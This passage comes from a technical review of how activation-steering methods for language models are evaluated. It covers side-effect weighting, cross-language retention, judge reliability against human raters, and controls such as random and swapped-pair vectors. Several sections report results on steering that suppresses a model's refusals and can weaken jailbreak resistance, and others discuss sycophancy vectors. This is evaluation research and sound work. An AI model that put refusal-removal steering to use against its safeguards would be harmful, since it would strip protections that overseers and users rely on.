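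The weights are less equal than they look. Social bias supplies two of the eleven measures, both from the same 20 questions per concept, while SuperGLUE's eight tasks together count as one. Dividing by the full range also understates damage on multiple-choice tests. A model that starts at 60% on MMLU can lose only 35 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing among four options, whereas a fluency grade can fall through its whole range.

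To test whether the result depends on how side effects are weighted, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both a stronger target effect and a smaller average side effect than prompt steering. When they drew evenly from all possible weightings, no method did in 99.8% of draws on the small model and 99.9% on the larger one. When they favoured weightings that concentrate on a few measures, these figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Prompt steering therefore doesn't need equal weighting to remain unbeaten, but a user who cares about only two or three of the measures might find a method that beats it on both target effect and side effects.

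Prompt steering can pass this check without being the best choice, because another method beats it only by having both a stronger target effect and less damage. A method with a weaker effect fails that test however little damage it does, as does one with a much stronger effect and slightly more damage. All million draws also reuse the same measured scores, so the percentages don't account for sampling error in those scores.

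The eleven measures rank the methods fairly similarly on the larger model and less consistently on the small one. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the small model already fails many of the harder questions, so its scores have less room to fall. Refusal of harmless requests is the clearest exception to the agreement between measures, since it correlates weakly or negatively with most of the others. A method that does well on knowledge and maths may still make the model refuse too much, and its place in the average ranking will not show that.

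### Keeping the concept in another language

For the cross-language test, Yang and colleagues keep one factor per method and give the model the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They use 50 concepts of the text genre, with 20 instructions each. Every change is relative to the unsteered model in the same language, since that model may do worse in Korean than in English to begin with. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with English first and the average of the other four languages second:

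| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.957 → 1.029 | 0.111 → 0.197 | 0.014 → 0.016 | 0.844 → 0.846 | 1.00 |
| PSR, every layer | 1.312 → 1.339 | 0.484 → 0.585 | 0.068 → 0.047 | 0.947 → 0.867 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 → 0.800 | 0.343 → 0.721 | 0.156 → 0.446 | 0.584 → 0.335 | 0.57 |
| RePS | 0.919 → 0.893 | 0.479 → 0.820 | 0.169 → 0.429 | 0.633 → 0.363 | 0.57 |
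| Difference of means | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.265 → 0.606 | 0.260 → 0.578 | 0.219 → 0.101 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.061 → 0.465 | 0.671 → 0.572 | 0.146 → 0.281 | 0.615 → 0.262 | 0.43 |

The difference of means and FLAS keep similar shares of their overall gain in the other languages, but for opposite reasons. The difference of means adds as much of the concept as it does in English, but its harm to both relevance and fluency more than doubles. FLAS loses over half of its concept gain, while its harm to relevance shrinks a little, perhaps because it adds less of the concept to the answer. A smaller factor might help the difference of means in Korean, but it would probably make FLAS worse, since FLAS already produces too little of the concept there.

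The difference-of-means pattern is more common. Of the 13 methods whose gain on this model is large enough to compare, 11 harm relevance more in the other languages and 9 harm fluency more, but most keep their concept gain. Most of these methods would therefore look robust in a test that checked only whether the concept still appeared.

A method with higher retention can also have a smaller gain in the new languages. PSR retains a smaller share of its gain than prompt steering does, but its English gain is larger, and so is its gain in the new languages (0.867 against 0.846). On Gemma-2-9B, the linear probe has the highest retention, at 1.23, although its gain is only 0.212 in English and 0.260 elsewhere. Prompt steering has a retention of 0.95, but its English gain is almost five times as large. Yang and colleagues leave out methods with an English gain below 0.1 because the ratio becomes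 unstable, but a method with a gain just above 0.1 can still rank first.

Choosing the factor on the English test prompts can inflate the English gain, which lowers retention because the English gain is the ratio's denominator. If a method's true gain is 0.50 in every language but its English gain is measured as 0.55 by chance, retention comes out at 0.91 even though transfer is perfect.

Luck cannot explain the lowest figures, though. Scores run from 0 to 2, so their standard deviation is at most 1, and the average of 1,000 independent English answers has a standard error of at most 0.032. Choosing the best of 14 equally good factors on those answers would add about 0.05 to the English gain on average. Subtracting that from the gain for difference of means would raise the method's retention from 0.46 to about 0.6. FLAS had only five factors to choose from, and the same kind of correction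 would raise its retention from 0.43 to about 0.45.

A factor can also score best on English prompts because it really does work better in English. Suppose one factor gains 0.50 in every language, while a stronger one gains 0.60 in English and 0.40 elsewhere. Choosing on English prompts selects the stronger factor and gives a retention of 0.67, although the same vector would have transferred fully with the weaker one. That result is fair for an operator who must use one factor in every language, but it understates how well the vector can transfer. Neither bias affects prompt steering, LoRA, LoReFT or full fine-tuning, because Yang and colleagues gave each of those only one setting, so the comparison somewhat favours prompting.

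Results on the larger model differ enough to give reason for caution about general claims for any method. On that model, the difference of means retains 0.88 and FLAS retains 0.70. FLAS now keeps most of its concept gain (1.150 in English, 1.011 outside English), but its score drops because its harm to relevance grows from 0.412 to 0.708. Model size may not be the cause of the different results, because Yang and colleagues apply the single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller one but only 48% through the larger one.

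### Effects on refusal, honesty and flattery

SteerScope steers towards concepts such as fishing and then checks safety, whereas *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) steers the safety behaviours themselves. It tries to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce social bias, and then measures other behaviours with 18 datasets in nine areas. These areas include reasoning, moral and political judgement, and what the paper calls social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking.

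They define effectiveness as the share of the remaining room for improvement that a method uses, averaged over the target datasets:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − unsteered score) ÷ (1 − unsteered score)

Going from 0.95 to 0.96 counts as 20% of the possible improvement, the same as going from 0.20 to 0.36. This gives a method credit for improving something already good, but it also magnifies small measurement errors when the starting score is high.

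Entanglement, their measure of side effects, is the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Siu and colleagues deliberately use raw changes here. Dividing by the remaining room for improvement, as the effectiveness formula does, would make a one-point change from 99% look as large as a 100-point change from 0%.

Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight than a plain average does, and it keeps gains from cancelling losses. If one of eleven scores falls by 55 points, entanglement is 0.17, compared with 0.05 if all eleven fall by five points. The trade between refusals and jailbreaks, which cancelled to zero before, now gives 0.085. But an improvement of 20 points raises entanglement as much as a loss of 20 points, so a method that made a model more honest as a by-product would get a worse score.

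Siu and colleagues therefore also split the total entanglement into harmful and beneficial parts, leaving out political views because neither direction is better. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes were larger and account for 84.3% of the squared total. In one case, removing refusals changed the scores for honesty and factual accuracy by 6.6 points, but only 30% of the squared change was harmful.

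The tests covered five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two methods that remove a difference-of-means direction from the activations, instead of adding one, worked best for suppressing refusals, with an effectiveness above 50% on Llama and Qwen. No method reached 20% effectiveness at reducing bias, and results for hallucination varied by model.

Side effects were largest for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement. Removing refusals changed the social scores by 12.9 points on average, almost all of it for the worse, and the largest single loss was 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left on Gemma and to the right on Llama, so testing only one model would have given the wrong conclusion about the other.

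Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Other studies found damage to knowledge and reasoning, but the procedure here makes large losses less likely. In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues discard any layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, effectiveness on refusal and hallucination rose, but entanglement often more than doubled. The reasoning tests also ask for a single letter rather than a long answer, in which a steered model would have more chance to go wrong.

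They also tried applying the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target behaviour. For refusal, this conditional steering was as effective as steering every prompt, and entanglement stayed close to the standard level. It did worse on bias because the bias questions are too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the similarity threshold.

Some of that success may depend on how the suite is built. Each side effect has its own dataset with its own style of prompt, so a gate can stay off during most side-effect tests just because their prompts look different from the target prompts. In ordinary use, a single message may combine a harmful request with a harmless one. Testing on such messages would show whether the gate responds to the target behaviour or only to the prompt style of each dataset.

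Siu and colleagues rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement. Like retention, this ratio can favour a method that has little effect. A method with 5% effectiveness and 0.6% entanglement scores 8.3, while one with 55% effectiveness and 7% entanglement scores 7.9. One of the five methods scores above 7 for bias on two models although it barely reduces bias. The benchmark also has no prompting baseline, so it can't separate the side effects of steering from those of the behaviour itself.

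### The cost of steering on exam questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) does include prompting, and measures one capability more closely. It tests Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds the SAE features that separate them, and sets those features to new values. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, reasoning step by step while Auto Steer or a prompt pushed them towards one of 14 behaviours. A judge graded behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

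| Model and measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

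Auto Steer changes the target behaviour more than the prompt does, but it lowers accuracy by 20 points on the small model and 13.5 on the large one. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting strikes the best balance. However, the prompt hardly changed the behaviour, raising the grade by only 0.02 on the 70-billion-parameter model, so it is unsurprising that it did little harm.

A fairer comparison would weaken Auto Steer until its behaviour grade matched the prompt's, and then compare accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues used only the vendor's default strength, so their experiment can't show how that comparison would turn out. Many customers would run the default, so the measured loss of accuracy matters to them, but a weaker setting might avoid much of it.

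Part of the drop in scores may come from formatting errors. The instructions asked for the answer inside a tag, and a reply without a valid tag counted as wrong. A steered model that could still work out the answer but rambled without giving a valid tag would score the same as one that had lost the knowledge. Both failures matter in a product, but they need different remedies, and counting missing answers separately would distinguish them. SteerScope avoids this ambiguity on MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options directly, but that method can't detect failures that appear only when a model writes out its reasoning.

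Accuracy varied widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. On the small model, steering to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering to be humorous cut it to 32.2% and to be educational to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. An educational tone hardly conflicts with answering exam questions, so the drop probably comes more from the intervention than from the behaviour. Prompting for the same behaviours caused no such losses, which fits this explanation, though it also produced less of each behaviour.

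Sprejer and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy and argue that steering disrupts the reasoning itself, not just the wording. The correlation is consistent with that explanation but too weak to establish it. It accounts for about 9% of the variation between answers, and missing tags alone would produce some correlation.

### Forecasting side effects

A full suite takes a lot of computing, and its results apply only to the vectors it tested. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026) tests whether researchers can predict a new vector's side effects without steering the model. To provide prediction targets, the study first measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, from concision to disclosing uncertainty, affects the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

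They steered at five strengths on 96 prompts, stayed within the range where the text remained readable, and had a judge score all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Each entry in the resulting table, the cross-effect matrix, is the change in one behaviour's score between the weakest and strongest usable steering with another behaviour's vector. For example, an entry of −0.4 for concision and expertise would mean that the strongest usable steering towards concision lowers the expertise score by 0.4 compared with the weakest.

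Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects depend on the direction of steering.

The measures in these suites also overlap. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A model becomes more elaborate on many behaviours at once, taking more initiative and explaining more, or it becomes terser on all of them. Length alone explains at most 19% of the measured effects, so the pattern isn't just a difference in answer length. If other suites behave similarly, many of their measures may reflect the same underlying change, and several bad results may not be separate kinds of damage.

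Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two steering vectors point the same way, is a poor predictor of side effects, though researchers often use it for this. In the matrix, 18% to 26% of the pairs with a significant effect in both directions have effects of opposite sign. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it must be wrong about one of the two effects. Even the best version of it explained only 23% of the variation. Similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict changes in refusal, so a vector that points well away from refusal may still weaken it.

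The proposed forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

predicted effect of behaviour i on behaviour j = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later, and rⱼ is a linear probe that detects behaviour j at that later layer. Suppose vᵢ is (1, 0), W turns it into (0.2, 0.8) and the probe is (−1, 0.5). The forecast is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, a slight increase in behaviour j. Taking the dot product of the probe with the original vector would have given −1, which has the wrong sign.

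W and the probes come from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while the matrix comes from about 128,000 steered ones. For behaviours left out of the measurements, the strongest tenth of the forecast's predictions got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecast predicts the size of side effects less well. A target behaviour's average sensitivity to other vectors better predicts which side effects will be largest. Across whole profiles of side effects, the rank correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measured data. Copying the profile of the most similar behaviour already in the matrix worked better than the forecast on all three models, so copying is the better choice for a team that already has a matrix.

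The method is useful for deciding which tests to run first on a new vector. A reassuring forecast does not justify skipping a safety test, because 22% to 32% of even the strongest predictions are wrong about the direction of the effect. The evaluation also covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes recognise well, and human raters confirmed the judge's ordering on just four of 15 main behaviours.

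### Models, concepts and shifts still missing

Apart from Llama 3.3 70B, the models in these four studies have at most 12 billion parameters. Auto Steer lowered that model's scores by fewer points than those of its 8-billion-parameter relative, but the two come from different Llama releases, and the same default setting may have a weaker effect on one of them. Showing that larger models tolerate steering better would require a comparison at equal target effect.

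The choice of targets also limits the results. SteerScope takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, many of which name a topic to mention. A vector for honesty or caution may do a different kind of damage. Siu and colleagues steer only behaviours with enough contrasting examples, use only English, and cut off open-ended answers after 64 tokens. The forecasting study excludes 15 to 20 behaviours per model as sources because steering did not reliably change them.

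Few of the tests vary the conditions under which side effects appear. SteerScope repeats only the concept, relevance and fluency grades in other languages. Its relevance rubric covers only topic, so an English reply to a Korean question could still earn full marks. Nobody has checked whether the same vectors weaken jailbreak resistance, maths or constraint following more in Korean than in English. The harm to relevance grew in the other languages for most of the methods compared on the small model, so a natural next experiment would be to run the other side-effect tests in those languages at the same steering factors.

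## Checks on the judges and the controls

Most studies of open-ended steering follow Wu and colleagues in relying on one language model's grades, even when they test new languages or questions. Having people grade the same responses can reveal the model's grading errors, which testing on new prompts would only repeat. Even reliable grades don't show why the behaviour changed, so researchers also need control interventions to measure how much of the effect they could get without the intended direction.

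### People and judge on the same responses

Xenos and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen2.5-32B, against 23 people. They took ten AxBench concepts, with six instructions for each, and collected responses from four steering methods (their own CCS, difference of means, PCA and Linear-AcT) and from the unsteered model. The judge failed to grade four of the 300 responses, which left 296. Each person graded 17 or 18 of these without knowing which method had produced them, and never saw two responses to the same instruction.

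Raters first saw the response alone and graded its fluency. A second screen added the instruction so they could grade relevance, and a third showed the concept. They couldn't go back. This order prevents knowledge of the concept from affecting the fluency grade, since a rater who knows the target is fishing might forgive a sudden remark about trout. Unlike AxBench's judge, the raters know the instruction when they grade the concept.

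| Grade | Same grade from two raters | Chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC2) | Correlation between people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |
| Relevance | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |

When two people graded the same response on concept, which measures the target effect, they disagreed almost half the time, even though the scale has only three points. No judge could agree closely with ratings that vary this much. The problem is worse because the "human" grade for 202 of the 296 responses came from only one rater.

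The fluency agreement of 0.780 is less impressive than it looks, because people gave 77% of the responses full marks. Two raters who handed out full marks at random at that rate would both do so 59% of the time, before counting matches on lower grades. Xenos and colleagues had a fair reason to choose AC2, since older coefficients heavily penalise such lopsided ratings, but the high value depends on that choice.

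They attribute the low correlation on fluency to the judge's stricter standard. The judge gave 175 responses a 1, and its average score was 0.33 points below the human average. Strictness is probably only part of the explanation. By a rough calculation from these proportions, a judge that ranked the responses in the same order as people, but demanded more for full marks, could have reached a correlation of about 0.45. The rest of the shortfall must come from noise in the ratings or from real disagreement about which responses read badly.

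The two correlations of 0.548 also need checking, because they are identical and match the 54.8% in the same table. The percentage fits the design, since 74 of the 135 possible pairs of ratings is 54.8%, but at least one of the correlations may be a copying error.

People ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge. CCS averaged 1.01 from both, and Linear-AcT, the runner-up, averaged 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other. The unsteered model was almost bound to come last and CCS was far ahead, so only the order of the other three methods was uncertain. A random guess would get that order right one time in six, compared with one in 120 for all five.

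Xenos and colleagues did not include prompting, so their study supports the judge's ranking of steering methods but not AxBench's most important comparison, between steering and prompting. They also left out code, maths and punctuation concepts. They excluded punctuation because successful steering there looks the same as broken text, which is also a reason to distrust any judge's grades on punctuation concepts.

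### What this agreement supports

A judge that is unreliable on single responses can still be accurate on average. Suppose its grade for a response typically differs from the consensus of many people by 0.6 points, and the errors are independent. Over 60 responses, the average is off by about 0.6 ÷ √60 = 0.08, and the difference between two methods' averages is off by about 0.11. The gap between CCS and Linear-AcT, at 0.35 or more, is much larger than that. Over 2,500 responses (500 concepts with five test instructions each), the error in the difference falls to about 0.02.

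By that standard, even PSR's lead of 0.045 over prompting on the larger Gemma model would be more than random judging error. But averaging removes only errors that are as likely to favour one method as the other. If the judge gives 0.05 points too much to answers that name the concept in the first sentence, and one method produces more such answers, that method's unfair advantage will be the same after 2,500 responses as after 60. When the gap is small, people therefore need to grade responses from both methods, even if overall agreement is high.

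A judge that is equally strict with every method can also distort a comparison, because losing a point lowers the harmonic mean more when the other scores are high. Lowering fluency from 2 to 1 reduces the mean from 2.0 to 1.5 for a response with full marks, and from 1.5 to 1.2 for one that scored 1 for concept and full marks otherwise. Deducting the same point from both responses therefore narrows the gap between strong and weak steering from 0.5 to 0.3.

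### The wording of the rubric

Some disagreement between people and judges comes from the instructions they follow. Under AxBench's rubric, a concept gets a 2 for "stronger and more natural integration". Xenos and colleagues found that people took "natural" to mean suited to the request, and marked down the out-of-place mentions that steering is meant to produce. The researchers told raters to consider only how well the concept fits into the sentences. They also replaced "sentence fragment" with "response" and asked raters to ignore lists and headings, which people otherwise treated as bad writing. The judge kept the original wording, so it and the human raters used slightly different criteria.

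Token limits can also lead a judge to penalise answers for being cut off. AxBench stops each answer at 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, and its fluency prompt instructs the judge to disregard completeness. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) built AxBench-style vectors to study how models arrange related concepts. They apparently thought AxBench's instruction was not enough, and rewrote the judge's rubric to explain that responses have a fixed token budget and may stop mid-sentence, and that the judge must "not penalise the response for where it stops".

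The clause can change a ranking. If a judge takes a point off every truncated answer, an otherwise perfect answer scores 1.5 instead of 2.0. A vector that makes the model terse would avoid the penalty because its answers end before the limit, so it would seem to steer better than a vector that makes the model wordy.

The new rubric has its own weakness. It gives zero to a response that ends mid-word because this is taken as a sign of a real failure. But the token limit can also cut a word in half, and the response then scores zero overall. Removing the unfinished last sentence before grading, as Xenos and colleagues did in their long conversations, avoids both problems.

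Cowley and colleagues also changed the relevance criterion from whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction, as in AxBench, to whether it attempts the task. If a user asks for a poem about autumn and the steered model lists facts about falling leaves, the answer would probably score 2 under AxBench's rubric and 1 under theirs. Scores under the two rubrics therefore aren't comparable, even though both papers report a harmonic mean on a scale from 0 to 2.

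Some targets can be checked without a judge. Cowley and colleagues steered towards specific temperatures and searched the output for the number. For Fahrenheit, the number appeared in only 3% to 20% of the relevant answers, depending on the layer, and the judge's scores were also low, at 0.12 to 0.34. Because the two measures agree, the low scores are unlikely to be due to a quirk of the judge.

### Win rates and answers that please the judge

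A judge's biases can affect AlpacaEval's own metric more than AxBench's grades, because the judge only has to choose which of two answers it prefers. Dubois and colleagues correct for the bias towards length by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Their correction can't remove a preference for confident phrasing or for lists, and a steering vector may change how much of either an answer contains.

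Researchers can test for such preferences by submitting one fixed text, written to impress the judge, in reply to every instruction and measuring how often it wins. A sound metric should score this text near zero. AxBench-style scoring offers some protection because an irrelevant answer scores zero, but only if the judge marks it as irrelevant, so the test is worth running there too.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

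A steering vector may change behaviour because it represents the intended concept or because adding any vector of that size disturbs the model. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. If the random vector reduces sycophancy as much as the sycophancy vector does, the reduction doesn't depend on the concept.

Another control keeps the data and the method but discards the labels. Yang and colleagues, for instance, include the difference of means between two random groups of training examples. This vector still reflects the style and topics of the data, so it is a stricter comparison than a randomly drawn vector.

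Controls are needed partly because a measure can be above zero even when there is no effect. Cowley and colleagues measured how closely the differences between vectors for water words, such as icy and boiling water, matched the differences between vectors for temperatures. The correlation was 0.62, but it still averaged 0.31 when the words were shuffled, because two differences that share a word resemble each other regardless of the labels. Comparing 0.62 with zero rather than 0.31 would have made the evidence look about twice as strong as it was.

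Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examine what these controls can establish. They first change how to match their strength. Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjust each one until it has the same effect on unrelated prompts:

disturbance = average of KL(unsteered next-token probabilities ‖ steered next-token probabilities)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Luo and colleagues scaled every vector to produce a KL divergence of about 0.1, without looking at the target behaviour.

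They then tested a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 questions. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds: random vectors, random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most, and difference-of-means vectors computed after swapping the positive and negative examples in each pair with probability one half.

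| Control | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that matched or beat the real vector | Cosine with the real vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector clearly beat the first two kinds. Against the third, the probability of doing so well by chance was (4 + 1) ÷ (320 + 1) = 0.016. This is below the usual 5% threshold, but Luo and colleagues had set theirs at 1% in advance, so they count the result as a failure.

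### Controls that resemble the real vector

The failure is weaker evidence about the vector than it seems, because many of the swapped-pair controls are near-copies of it. All four controls that matched it had cosine similarities to it between 0.80 and 0.93.

For example, suppose four pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0). Swapping the last pair changes its difference to (−3, 1) and the mean to (1.5, 0.5). This new mean is only about half as long as the original, but its cosine with the original is 0.95, and matching its strength to the original's restores most of the lost length. The control is then almost the same as the intervention it is meant to test.

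Luo and colleagues derive a rough rule for how serious the problem is. With dᵢ for the difference in pair i and u for the direction of the mean difference, scaled to length one:

A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) ÷ (root mean square of the length of dᵢ)

A approximates the standard deviation of the cosines between the controls and the real vector. For this vector, A is 0.61 and the measured standard deviation is 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the standard deviation. It was never below 0.44 in 21 combinations of data, model and layer, all using Qwen models.

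Random vectors have the opposite weakness. In a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost always at right angles to the real vector, so they are easy to beat. Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls to see how the effect depends on the cosine:

| Cosine with the real vector | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the real vector's effect | −80% | 29% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

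A vector with a cosine of only 0.30 to the tested direction produces almost three quarters of the effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but not that this direction is the one for sycophancy. A vector for a neighbouring trait, such as a general tendency to disagree, might work nearly as well.

The results show that the vector does more than disturb the model. Reversing it moved the preference by −3.90, close in size to the original 4.23 but opposite in sign, whereas a pure disturbance would have the same effect in both directions. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because Luo and colleagues did this cosine analysis after seeing the results, on one behaviour and one layer of one model, and the pooled controls differ in more than their cosine.

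They also required the vector to do well on its worst questions, and it failed this requirement against all three kinds of control. On seven of the 128 questions, it moved the preference at least 1.5 logits in the wrong direction. They say they don't know how often this part of the test would detect a good vector. Some vectors can pass, since those that make the model continue in French passed the complete test in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But those passes no longer hold if the assumption that swapping a pair is equally likely either way is relaxed slightly.

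### Truthful or merely contrary

Another kind of control keeps the vector the same and changes the situation. A model steered against sycophancy should correct a user who is wrong and agree with one who is right. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one with a mistaken user and one with a correct user, and tested two models with two automatic scoring methods. The vectors improved the score with mistaken users in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, they also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the model had become more contrary rather than more truthful. Testing only mistaken users, the natural choice for a vector against sycophancy, would have missed this.

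The fourth case, Qwen with one of the two scoring methods, looked like genuine correction, but the grades three people gave to freely written answers contradicted this. Steering increased the number of correct facts given to mistaken users by only one in 64 for Qwen, compared with 11 in 64 for DeepSeek, although the automatic scores had favoured Qwen. Neither model showed a clear loss when the user was right.

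Luo and colleagues had also planned to use a Gemma model to judge the written answers if its agreement with the human raters reached an F1 score of at least 0.80, averaged over the answer categories. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The judge averaged 0.56 and scored zero on at least one of the main categories.

Human inconsistency can't explain the judge's poor result in this study, because all three raters agreed on whether each answer supported the true fact. That question is much easier than how naturally a concept fits into a text. A precise rubric makes it possible to tell whether the people or the judge are wrong, because a vague one can make both look unreliable. The grades cover only the opening of nearly every answer, because of a 64-token limit, so a model that first contradicted the user and later conceded the point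 would count as contradicting.
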